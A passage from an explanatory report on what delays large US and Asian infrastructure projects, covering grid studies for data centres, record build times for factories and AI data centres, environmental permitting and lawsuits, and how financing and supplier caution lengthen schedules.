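Large consumers need studies for much the same reasons as power plants, but their wait is harder to measure. PJM has no queue for them. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM relies on local utilities to report expected new demand, which it reviews once a year. The best single figure is still JLL's average of four years for a data centre to get power.

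On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for connecting large consumers. FERC (2026) suggested counting new commercial and industrial customers as large if their demand peaks at 50 MW or more. It found that the study of a connection request should take 60 to 90 days. In some regions these studies take about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and the growing number of requests is delaying them.

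Cutting the study from nine months to three would save six months of a four-year wait. Most of the remaining time is spent building new lines and substations and waiting for their equipment. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data centre taking full service would probably have to wait until all necessary upgrades were complete.

Interruptible service could therefore save much more time. The data centre connects early and agrees to reduce its use of the grid when power is short. Suppose the existing lines can supply it for all but 100 hours of the year. Instead of waiting years for an upgrade that it needs about 1% of the time, the data centre can start straight away and use batteries or its own generators for those 100 hours, or slow down its computing. This works only if the local connection is ready and the grid has enough spare capacity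 the rest of the time.

FERC had already told PJM to offer such services to data centres beside a power plant. Of the three kinds listed by the National Law Review, one is temporary and interruptible, and the other two limit how much power the customer can draw. The June orders asked all six operators for similar options. One proposal before FERC would have moved flexible consumers to the front of the queue, with studies taking as little as 60 days, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central US, already offers 90-day studies to large consumers that bring their own generation.

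Elsewhere the rules are unsettled. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large consumers that lacked matching new power plants when supplies were short. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. In November PJM responded to the June orders by proposing to study consumers and generators together in a one-year review, as Howland reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That is at least four times as long as FERC's target for consumers alone, but it could still save time if a data centre and its power plant would otherwise need separate studies.

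### Getting more from existing routes

The quickest way to avoid a dispute over a new route is to replace the wires on existing towers, which is called reconductoring. A conventional wire has a steel core that expands as the current heats it. This makes the wire sag, so the operator has to limit the current to keep the wire safely above the ground. Newer wires have a core of carbon or ceramic fibres, which expands much less. The core is also lighter and stronger, which leaves room for more aluminium in a wire of the same width.

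Researchers at GridLab and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2024 that replacing a line's wires with higher-capacity ones roughly doubles the power it can carry and takes 18 to 36 months. Crews can sometimes do the work without switching the line off, as the utility AEP did in south Texas, where it replaced the wires on about 240 miles of high-voltage line and finished in 2015.

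The power a line loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current through a new wire with 25% less resistance makes the loss 2² × 0.75 = 3 times as large. The larger problem is that new wires usually add little capacity to long lines, where the need to keep voltages stable limits the current before sag does. Reconductoring therefore helps mainly on short and medium-length lines. It could strengthen the grid around Phoenix, but it couldn't have replaced SunZia, because New Mexico had no line of that size to rewire. The substations at each end of a rewired line may also need larger transformers, which have long waits.

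Operators can gain some capacity without changing the wires. Dynamic line rating uses sensors or weather data to calculate how much current a line can safely carry at a given moment, instead of assuming a hot day with little wind. It takes months to install and often adds 10 to 30% more capacity, though the gain is smallest in hot, still weather, when demand for air conditioning may be highest. According to Latitude Media, the June orders require operators to consider such technologies for large consumers.

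Developers can also add a plant to a grid connection that another plant doesn't fully use. For example, a battery beside a solar farm can send out power in the evening, when the connection would otherwise be idle, without raising the site's maximum output. Grid operators in the Midwest and central US are studying about 29 GW of such projects, mostly batteries (Howland 2026, *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway*). PJM has had little success with such projects, and observers blame its rules for combining different kinds of plant on one site.

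## How fast can large factories and data centres be built?

A large car or battery factory takes about a year to build in China and about two in most Western countries. The fastest data centre to reach 1 GW took about 16 months from land clearing, and the next two took 25 and 29. Unlike fabs and power plants, these projects rarely wait years for a single machine, so they are the best evidence of how far money and good organisation can shorten the physical work.

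### Ordinary and record times for factories

Denain and Rivière think that a new Chinese factory, which usually takes 10 to 12 months, could take 6 to 9 when demand is enormous and money is not a constraint. Putting up the building is easier than installing and qualifying precision equipment, developing the production process and training the workers, although training can run in parallel with construction.

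Tesla started similar car factories in three countries within two years, so their construction times are fairly easy to compare. The Shanghai plant broke ground in January 2019 and produced its first cars for customers 11 months later, in December. The Texas plant took 21 months, from July 2020 to its first deliveries in April 2022. *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), a list from the Project Management Institute, dates the groundbreaking of the plant near Berlin to late May 2020. That plant opened about 22 months later, in March 2022. The pandemic may have slowed the two Western plants, but it also hit Shanghai, where Tesla still finished the main building of the second phase in less than five months.

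A Western company can save time by converting a factory it already has. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and that switching Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars takes 8 to 10. That is more than a year faster than building a new plant in the US, but it saves little or no time in China, where new plants go up just as fast. The owner loses the old line's output during the conversion, and each suitable plant can be used this way only once.

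### How long did Tesla Shanghai take?

Published figures for how long the Shanghai car plant took to build range from 168 days to 12 months. Most of them are consistent once you account for their different start and end points.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Electricity connected | 168 working days |
| Groundbreaking, 7 January 2019 | Acceptance certificate, 19 August 2019 | 7.5 months |
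| Groundbreaking | Trial production, announced 23 October 2019 | about 9 months |
| Groundbreaking | First cars for customers, December 2019 | about 11 months |
| Land acquired | First product | 12 months |

The 168 days of construction were working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, though they are often taken for calendar days. They would span nearly eight months at five days a week, or five and a half months at seven. The magazine gives the total as "about six months", which implies that crews worked most weekends. That is plausible, since they also worked multiple shifts, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*.

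Denain and Rivière's figure of 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production at Tesla's Shanghai factory looks slightly too low. It would put the first trial cars in early September, but most accounts date them to October, so 9 months is a safer estimate. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019) gives 10 months.

Tesla's battery plant in the same district took nine months from acquiring the land to the first product in February 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation*. That was three months less than the car plant took. Construction took about seven of the nine months, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's energy storage plant in Lin-gang nearing completion* (2024). But Lin-gang Special Area's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) reports that officials had been helping Tesla with the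 approvals since December 2023, 14 months before the first product.

### Data centres

The best-known record belongs to Colossus, the data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in Memphis in 2024. Elon Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). He did not define the start, but counting back gives early May. Training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, according to Nvidia's press release in TechPowerUp (2024). Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that 16 months is usually considered very impressive for a similar project.

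Some later accounts overstate the record. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes a 300 MW facility built in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had only about 139 MW of IT power (power for computing equipment, excluding cooling) in early September 2024 and reached 278 MW in February 2025. xAI also started with a closed Electrolux factory instead of constructing a new building.

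Better evidence comes from the much larger sites that Epoch AI follows by satellite. The dates below come from its pages on the three largest: *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The forecasts in the last column come from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

| Site | Land clearing | First power | 1 GW, including cooling | Forecast for 1 GW, made in November 2025 |
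|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | by June 2026 (16 months) | February 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (25 months) | January 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (29 months, estimated) | July 2026 |

All three sites reached 1 GW two to four months later than forecast. Epoch AI had expected two more sites, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and a Microsoft site near Atlanta, to pass 1 GW by May 2026. In late November, it estimated their IT power at 676 and 636 MW, which is probably less than 1 GW each even with a generous allowance for cooling. A delay of a few months is small for projects of this size, but it is a reason to be cautious about the completion dates now published for 2027 and 2028.

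xAI's second site illustrates how a record can shrink. In 2025, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 had reached 200 MW in six months and could reach a gigawatt three months later. Satellite images from early September 2025, about six months after land clearing, do show enough cooling for 200 MW. The gas turbines were not yet fully connected, though, and the first cluster started about six weeks later. The gigawatt took another eight months. Colossus 2 has kept growing since, and at 1,246 MW of IT power it was the largest AI data centre in the world in late November 2026.

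### How Epoch AI dates a data centre

Epoch AI measures build time from when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or construction. If there is no direct evidence that a building is running, the researchers assume it starts up 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing. They estimate IT power from the number of chips, if known, or from the size and number of the cooling units outside. To get the power of the whole facility, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The 1 GW dates in the table use these multipliers.

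About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This makes it hard to tell when a site passed 1 GW, because one that seems to have just done so may really have 750 MW or 1.4 GW. Sharp satellite images are also infrequent, so a change may be weeks old before anyone sees it. New Carlisle is especially hard to measure because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling units. The 150-day rule also failed there, and the researchers added four months for two later buildings because the equipment around them was unfinished.

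Companies use different starting points as well. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), Amazon says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI dates the same seven buildings to 16 months after land clearing. Seven months of that gap come from Epoch AI's earlier start date. The other two or so come from the end date, which Epoch AI estimated using its rule about roofs, while Amazon presumably knew when it had switched the buildings on.

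### What the fastest builders did, and what it cost

Reusing a building probably saved xAI the most time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a new Stargate site in Texas where steel framing started five and a half months after land clearing, and the first building was still getting its roof three months after that. Colossus 2 also began in an existing building, and its lead over New Carlisle and Abilene at first power was about eight months, roughly the time it takes to get a roof up. But an old factory seldom has the power supply or cooling a data centre needs. Meta has tried a cheaper kind of shell, putting data centres in temporary tents with a target of six months each, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). A tent presumably won't last as long as a building, but that matters less because the chips inside will be obsolete in a few years.

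Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory. Batteries, chillers, mobile turbines and racks of chips arrive at a data centre nearly ready to connect. Because its racks came this way, xAI could start training 19 days after the first one arrived. The builder then depends on the factory to deliver on time and without faults, and at the Vogtle nuclear plant, factory-built parts arrived late and with faults.

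Designing while building saves time because crews can start the foundations before the drawings for the upper floors exist. The risk is that a late design change can force them to tear out finished work. The method is much safer when most of the design already exists. Tesla's Shanghai plant made a car that the company had already been producing in California for two years, so its engineers had already made many of the expensive mistakes. CleanTechnica reports that the plant cost 65% less than Tesla's American production line for the same model. Lower Chinese costs must explain part of the difference, but the plant at least shows that building quickly doesn't have to be expensive.

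Extra shifts cost more in wages, and tired night workers tend to make more mistakes and have more accidents. An owner who orders equipment before the design or permits are final risks paying for machines that don't fit or that nobody can use.

Tesla started work in Shanghai with its approvals largely settled. It also got land quickly and borrowed from state-owned banks. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek took this as a sign of Beijing's strong support. That support could be withdrawn, and the magazine noted that Musk, usually outspoken on Twitter, had become remarkably careful when writing about China.

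Temporary power did the most visible harm to other people, because those living near the gas turbines breathe the exhaust. xAI brought mobile gas generators to Memphis in June 2024, three months before the first cluster started up, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the site's gas turbines grew to 420 MW and initially had no permits. The area's air had already exceeded federal pollution limits for three years in a row. For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval there was faster, according to Epoch AI.

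Companies accept the financial costs of building quickly because idle chips are expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle costs about $430 million a month. Paying 10% more for construction, or $1.2 billion, is therefore worth it if it saves the chips from three months in storage. A car factory has no comparable stock of fast-ageing equipment, so its owner has less reason to pay for speed.

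### Production in wartime

Wars are the closest thing to a test of what happens when money and approvals stop mattering. Denain and Rivière collected six cases and calculated how much output multiplied each year before and after the shock. The doubling times in the last column follow from their figures:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly multiplier)

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
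|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small camera-guided (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

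Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a demand shock raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber is far above that range and drones are below it.

American tank and aircraft production grew so fast largely because the government converted car factories, which already had buildings, machine tools and trained workers. In exchange, the country gave up new cars. Reusing the Electrolux plant was the same approach on a smaller scale. This kind of growth can last only until there are no more car factories to convert. Production also fell sharply once the military stopped ordering.

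Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry to convert. Even with the government paying for new plants, building the industry took four years. The five-month doubling time looks impressive mainly because output started near zero. The four years would have mattered more to a country that needed rubber in the first year of the war.

The Ukraine cases are less clear. Western governments wanted more shells but never reorganised their economies to get them, so a multiplier of 1.7 is probably well below what was physically possible. The figure of 32% annual growth for drones is odd, because Denain and Rivière also describe FPV production growing from small workshops to more than 2 million a year, which must have required much faster growth at some point. The row may include civilian drones, which would hide most of the increase. Either way, makers of small drones could expand without waiting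 for large factories, because people can assemble the drones at a bench from parts that other industries already make in bulk.

Berg and Ho consider what a similar mobilisation could do for AI. They assume that the US government spends up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, and gathers the country's AI chips into one project. They expect it could build data centres much faster but doubt that it could speed up power plants as much. For the first few years, the project would therefore get much of its power by diverting it from others. It would claim gas plants that other developers were already building, or take electricity from existing plants nearby, using a law that lets the government put its own orders first.

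### Do the records carry over to fabs and power plants?

Colossus took about a quarter of the time that Berg and Ho call very impressive. The Rabigh gas plant in Saudi Arabia used several of the same methods, but its planned time from contract to completion is only 12 to 17% shorter than usual. Its crews still had to assemble a large connected machine in a fixed order. Now that turbines take years to arrive, faster assembly would save an even smaller share of the total time.

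Taiwan arguably holds the record for building fabs quickly, since its ordinary projects take half as long as American ones. Using the same methods in the US could save up to a year and a half, but only after American contractors had gained similar experience. It would be hard to build much faster than Taiwan does by adding workers, because fab projects already use so many. TSMC has used more than five times as many in Arizona as the roughly 2,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for building a Tesla factory.

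Few old factories could meet a fab's standards for vibration and clean air, but existing fabs can be upgraded. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade takes about two years, compared with four to five for building a new fab. Waiting for tools takes 12 to 18 months of the upgrade, and installing them and raising output takes the rest. A data centre has almost no equivalent to raising output, because its chips arrive already tested and every rack does much the same job.

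Few companies at a time could copy xAI's use of rented turbines. According to Cleanview, xAI's commitments with the rental company Solaris total about 1,140 MW, or 67% of Solaris's order book.

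## How much of the delay comes from permits and lawsuits?

Permits take about a year for many large American projects, and two to four years for those that need a full federal environmental review. Lawsuits add years to some projects. But developers can do much of their design work and fundraising while they wait for permits, so abolishing permits would usually save less time than permitting takes.

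### Which approvals a project needs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they make major decisions. It covers a private project only if the project needs something from a federal agency. When NEPA covers a clean energy project, it is often because the site is on federal or tribal land or the developer gets a federal grant or loan, according to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force.

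The lightest form of review, a categorical exclusion, takes days or weeks and covers kinds of decisions that normally have no significant environmental effect. An environmental assessment is more detailed, and an environmental impact statement is the full study. Since 2023 the law has set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for a statement, though the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, notes that agencies can extend both.

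| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | The agency whose land, money or permit the project needs | Only if there is such a federal decision |
| Air permit | Usually the state environmental agency | Before building a large source of emissions, such as a gas plant |
| Wetlands permit | US Army Corps of Engineers | Before filling protected wetlands or streams |
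| Wastewater permit | Usually the state | Before discharging into a river or lake |
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Almost always |

Developers can apply for most of these permits at the same time, while engineers are still working on the design and banks are still negotiating. The design has to show what the plant will emit and how much land it will cover, and changing it later can reopen an approval. Building permits usually come last because they require the most detailed drawings, though many cities will approve the foundations before the rest of the building. Construction generally can't start until the air and wetlands permits are issued.

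### How long a full federal review takes

People most often quote an average of 4.5 years for environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI cites this average as a reason that a new fab could take years longer than its construction time, although it expects reviews to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives the latest official figure, a median of 2.2 years for 2024. More than half of the difference comes from a change in how the council measures the time.

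| Reviews completed | Mean, notice to decision | Median, notice to decision | Median, notice to final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–18 | 4.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 2021–24 | 3.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 2024 | – | – | 2.2 years |

All of these review times start when the agency formally announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement. Using the median instead of the mean lowers the figure by a year, because a few reviews take more than a decade. Measuring to the final statement instead of the agency's later decision on the project lowers it by another 0.3 years. Only the remaining year of the difference is a real improvement.

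The median is a better guide to what a typical developer faces, but the mean matters for the economy as a whole, especially if the largest projects have the slowest reviews.

The council did not subtract pauses, so a review that stops for a year while the developer redesigns the project counts as a year longer. Other problems make the figures too low, because the council left out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled, and the formal notice can come late. Alex Herrgott, who used to lead the federal permitting council and now runs a group that campaigns for faster permits, says agencies often made companies spend months on studies before issuing the notice. He claims the Trump administration has ended this practice (Soraghan 2026, *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*).

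### Why most projects lose less time than this

About 1% of federal environmental reviews are full environmental impact statements, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of about 32,000 energy reviews were categorical exclusions. These percentages are a little misleading, because a small research grant counts the same as a 500-mile power line, and larger projects are more likely to need a full statement.

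About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, and most of it needs no federal review. Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster* found that 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity installed over its study period had gone through NEPA review. Solar farms that need a full environmental impact statement complete it in a median of 21 months, compared with 33 months for all low-carbon projects in Zapatka and Landau's data. Long power lines in the West usually need federal review because they can hardly avoid federal land.

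Even a full review may not delay a plant's completion if the owner orders the slowest-arriving equipment early enough. Suppose a gas plant needs a 26-month review and then 24 months of construction, and its turbine takes 60 months to arrive. If the owner orders the turbine on the day the review starts, the review adds no delay, because the rest of the plant is ready in month 50, ten months before the turbine arrives. If the owner orders the turbine only after approval, it arrives in month 86, and the review delays the plant by the full 26 months.

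### How often do lawsuits follow?

Opponents often sue over large energy projects. *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, from Resources for the Future, found lawsuits over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. In nearly every case, opponents sued after the agency had made its decision, so a lawsuit typically begins just when the developer hopes to start building.

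Studies disagree about how much time lawsuits add. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases, found that the median project spent 1 year and 7 months in legal proceedings. Resources for the Future found that wind and solar projects took about as long to start operating with a lawsuit as without one.

These findings are compatible, because construction can continue during a lawsuit unless a judge halts it. SunZia's crews kept building while opponents fought the line's Arizona section in court. Time in court is therefore a poor measure of delay. But the comparison of finished projects leaves out any project that a lawsuit stopped or whose lenders it scared away. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) criticises the Breakthrough Institute for drawing sweeping conclusions despite limits in its method that the institute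 partly acknowledges.

When a court does cancel an approval, the delay can be long. In December 2021, federal regulators approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of eastern Utah. An appeals court threw out the approval in August 2023 because the environmental review had not fully considered the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in May 2025, nearly three and a half years after the approval.

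Such defeats are fairly rare. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025, and federal agencies won 71% of them outright. Agencies won 83% of the cases about full environmental impact statements but only 60% of those about shorter environmental assessments. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer who gets a lighter review may lose some of the saved time in court.

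### What has changed since 2024

**Subsidised fabs.** In 2022 Congress created large grants for chip factories, and accepting one could bring a private fab under NEPA. In October 2024 it exempted fabs from NEPA if they started construction by the end of that year, received grants covering no more than a tenth of their cost, or took only federal loans. Few fabs, if any, seem to have opened sooner as a result. TSMC was already starting volume production at its first Arizona fab, and Intel was slowing its Ohio project for lack of customers. Micron's New York project still faced environmental review because its site contains wetlands and so needed an Army Corps permit, and because the state has its own review law.

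In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that agencies have to study only the project in front of them, not the effects of separate projects that it might encourage. It also held that a flawed environmental impact statement is not always enough reason to cancel an approval. Agencies won 92% of the appeals decided in the rest of 2025, according to Danko and colleagues, which implies that they had won a little under 60% of those decided earlier in the year. The ruling probably explains part of the increase, but a dozen or so cases are too few to show how much. Judges were already reluctant to cancel approvals, and they left them in place in all three of the year's appeals about remedies.

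The Trump administration withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules, and agencies wrote their own, with deadlines and page limits, according to the National Law Review. A White House spokesperson told Soraghan that the Interior Department now completes impact statements in "28 days at most". After finishing its environmental review of a gas pipeline, FERC took an average of 178 days to approve the project under President Biden and 102 days in 2025. Part of that drop of about two and a half months only reverses a sharp increase under Biden.

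Nobody has yet shown that projects are finished sooner. Herrgott says developers are reaching the draft statement 30 to 50% faster, but Ted Boling, a lawyer who spent decades working on federal permits, told Soraghan that the government had not released enough solid data to tell. Most projects that got their permits in 2025 would still be under construction. The administration has also been selective about which projects it speeds up, and has used its legal powers to block wind projects.

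The US House of Representatives passed a permitting bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025. It would give opponents only 150 days to sue and make it harder for judges to cancel approvals. The administration's moves against wind power then stalled negotiations for more than two months, but talks had resumed by March 2026, according to Soraghan. Democrats want any deal to stop future administrations from using permits against technologies they dislike.

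### South Korea's plan to save two years

In November 2026 South Korea set out to open new fabs at least two years ahead of schedule by speeding up approvals and infrastructure, rather than by building the fabs themselves faster (Wang 2026, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*). The government therefore seems to believe that the approvals and infrastructure it handles cause at least two years of avoidable delay.

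The South Korean government chose Samsung's planned site at Yongin, south of Seoul, in March 2023. Financial News' *Samsung says first fab at Yongin semiconductor plant to begin operations* (2026) reports that Samsung has moved up the first fab's opening by one to two years, to 2029. The earlier schedule therefore allowed seven or eight years between choosing the site and starting operations, and saving two years would shorten that by about a quarter.

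Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*, reports that the South Korean government approved the plan for the Yongin chip complex in 1 year and 9 months, compared with an average of 4.5 years for national industrial complexes. Compensation for landowners began 19 months earlier than usual. Site preparation was due to start in October 2026, and Samsung should be able to begin building in 2028. The fabs themselves need separate permits. A city official said permits for a neighbouring SK hynix fab would take about a year if all went to plan, but could take more than twice as long on the usual schedule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Like Kumamoto TSMC," Yongin City Makes All-Out Effort to Shorten SK Hynix*.

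Permitting is only part of the two years, which also include building power lines and water pipes and buying land. Financial News reports that, to start this work sooner, the government has exempted power and water projects for chip complexes from preliminary feasibility reviews, which test whether public spending is worthwhile.

The people affected may not agree. According to Ko, only 43% of Yongin's landowners had accepted the compensation offered by October, and the others were asking for more in expropriation proceedings. Residents also object to new transmission towers and to plans to supply the fabs with water. South Korea can take the land without the owners' consent, which hurts the owners but makes its schedule more believable than a similar American one would be.

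The schedule for a second complex, in the southwest, is even more ambitious. *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (Nam, 2026) reports that a vice minister said securing land had taken seven to nine years at Yongin and should take two or three at the new complex. The government chose the Yongin site only in 2023, so seven to nine years can't have passed, and he may have meant the original schedule. The new site is a military air base, and efforts to move it had stalled for more than a decade because nearby towns refused to take it. The government now wants to move the base's functions to another airfield by mid-2028 and finish the first phase of a fab by 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jongkwan*. That leaves at most a year and a half for construction on the base itself, less than TSMC usually needs in Taiwan.

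### Is the time well spent?

Environmental review lets people affected by a project find out what it will do and object while it can still be changed. It can also help the developer. Boling points out that public comments alert agencies to problems that a judge might otherwise use to block the project. He told Soraghan that an agency that skips them will be "flying blind in court". Environmental groups have already sued over nine mining, oil and gas projects whose reviews the Interior Department completed without public comment. Permits are meant to prevent cases like xAI's in Memphis, where the company initially ran gas turbines without permits even though the air was already bad.

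Defenders of NEPA also doubt that it causes much of the delay. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late, and Zapatka and Landau cite financing, supply chains and understaffed agencies as causes.

Critics accept the purpose of environmental review but say the process has grown beyond what that purpose requires. At a House hearing in July 2025, transcribed in the Carbon Capture Coalition's *House Natural Resources Hearing on Permitting Purgatory* (2025), a speaker quoted the Supreme Court's complaint that a "legislative acorn" had become a "judicial oak" and said the average environmental impact statement in 2020 ran to 661 pages. Agencies have an incentive to write at such length because a judge may fault them for whatever they leave out. Agencies won about 80% of appeals between 2013 and 2022, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding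 NEPA Litigation* concludes that lawsuits mainly cause delay. The win rate alone doesn't establish this, since the threat of a lawsuit may be what makes agencies careful enough to win.

The critics have a stronger case against delays that add nothing to the analysis. Agencies have had to wait at least 30 days between a final statement and a decision, but the Council on Environmental Quality found that they took more than five months on average. Herrgott says one project saved eight months when two agencies studied its effects on salmon together instead of in turn. Agencies can also reuse a broad study of a region or technology for each project it covers. According to Zapatka and Landau, full statements that did so took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones, although the sample is small and the figures exclude the time spent on the broad study. Savings like these needn't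 weaken anyone's protection, but cutting a two-year study to 28 days almost certainly does, unless most of the work is done before the 28 days begin.

None of this helps a developer whose neighbours refuse to accept the project. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, November 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The measures restrict construction in various ways. Some developers will move to another town, where they will need new land, new permits and another grid study. Others may try to win consent by addressing the objections, which are mostly about electricity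 bills, water use and air pollution. A company that brings its own clean power and uses little water has a better chance, but it will usually need more equipment and more time to get it.

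## How do financing and the fear of overbuilding lengthen the wait?

When a town rejects a data centre, the loans and equipment orders that depended on approval also stop. Raising money may take only a few months, but it often has to wait for earlier steps, and later steps have to wait for it. Suppliers add further delay because they won't build new factories until they trust that demand will last.

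### The final investment decision

A developer first pays for studies, a preliminary design and permit applications, which usually cost a small share of the project's total. Much of the remaining money often comes from banks. In *project finance*, a common arrangement for power plants, the banks can claim only the plant and its income if the borrower defaults, and a half-built plant without a permit is worth very little. So before lending, they want permits, land rights, a construction contract at a fairly firm price, a delivery date for the main equipment, and a customer who has promised to buy most of the output for years. The owners make the final investment decision once all or nearly all of these are in place.

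The conditions also depend on one another. A customer wants a price and a start date before signing. The developer can't offer either without a quote for the turbine, and the turbine maker wants a deposit to hold the quote. Suppose a plant has these steps:

- Permits take 18 months.
- The customer contract and the loans take another 6 months.
- The main equipment takes 30 months to arrive, and the building takes 12.
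- Installation and testing take 6 months.

If the owner orders the equipment only after signing the loans, the project takes 18 + 6 + 30 + 6 = 60 months. A company that pays with its own cash can order on the first day and finish in max(18 + 12, 30) + 6 = 36 months, even though the permit and the physical work take just as long.

Ordering early is a gamble on the permit. It pays if

chance of approval × gain from finishing early > chance of refusal × loss on the order

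If the chance of approval is 80% and the owner could lose a $25 million deposit, the gain has to exceed $6.25 million to justify the risk. A large plant should easily earn that in two extra years. If the owner could lose $300 million, the full price of a large turbine, the gain has to exceed $75 million. Many small developers couldn't survive that loss, even if the odds were good.

### What time costs

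A project earns nothing until it runs, but its owner pays interest on the money already spent. If spending is even over a build of T years, the first dollar waits T years and the last dollar hardly waits at all, so the average wait is T/2. At an interest rate i, the cost therefore grows by roughly

interest during construction ≈ i × T ÷ 2

At an 8% interest rate, this adds 8% to the cost of a two-year build and 32% to the cost of an eight-year build. Compounding, which the formula ignores, raises the second figure to about 38%. For a plant that costs $10 billion before interest, the interest comes to $0.8 billion over two years or $3.8 billion over eight. The slower plant also starts earning six years later, and at 8% a dollar received six years later is worth 63 cents.

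Interest is also why owners put off the final investment decision. A year's delay costs $8 million in interest if the owner has spent $100 million on studies and permits, but $800 million if a finished $10 billion plant is standing idle. It therefore makes sense to settle every doubt while waiting is cheap, even though this lengthens the project.

### Why suppliers build too little

A manufacturer that expands has to judge demand much further ahead than its customers do. Suppose a factory for turbine parts costs $600 million, takes two years to build and earns $100 million a year when it is full. Even without interest, the owner gets the money back only if demand stays strong for eight years after the decision to build. If the boom ends after six years, the owner loses $200 million. An owner who doesn't build can keep the old factories full and charge high prices while the boom lasts.

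Forecasts for AI make this judgement especially hard. Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, describe two scenarios. In one, the leading AI company is adding a gigawatt of computing infrastructure every week by 2036. In the other, investment crashes around 2029 and then grows by 5% a year from 2032. A turbine factory that opened in 2029 would be far too small in the first scenario and possibly idle in the second. They add that the companies making such equipment mostly don't expect AI to transform the economy and have been hurt by earlier swings in demand.

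### The turbine boom and bust

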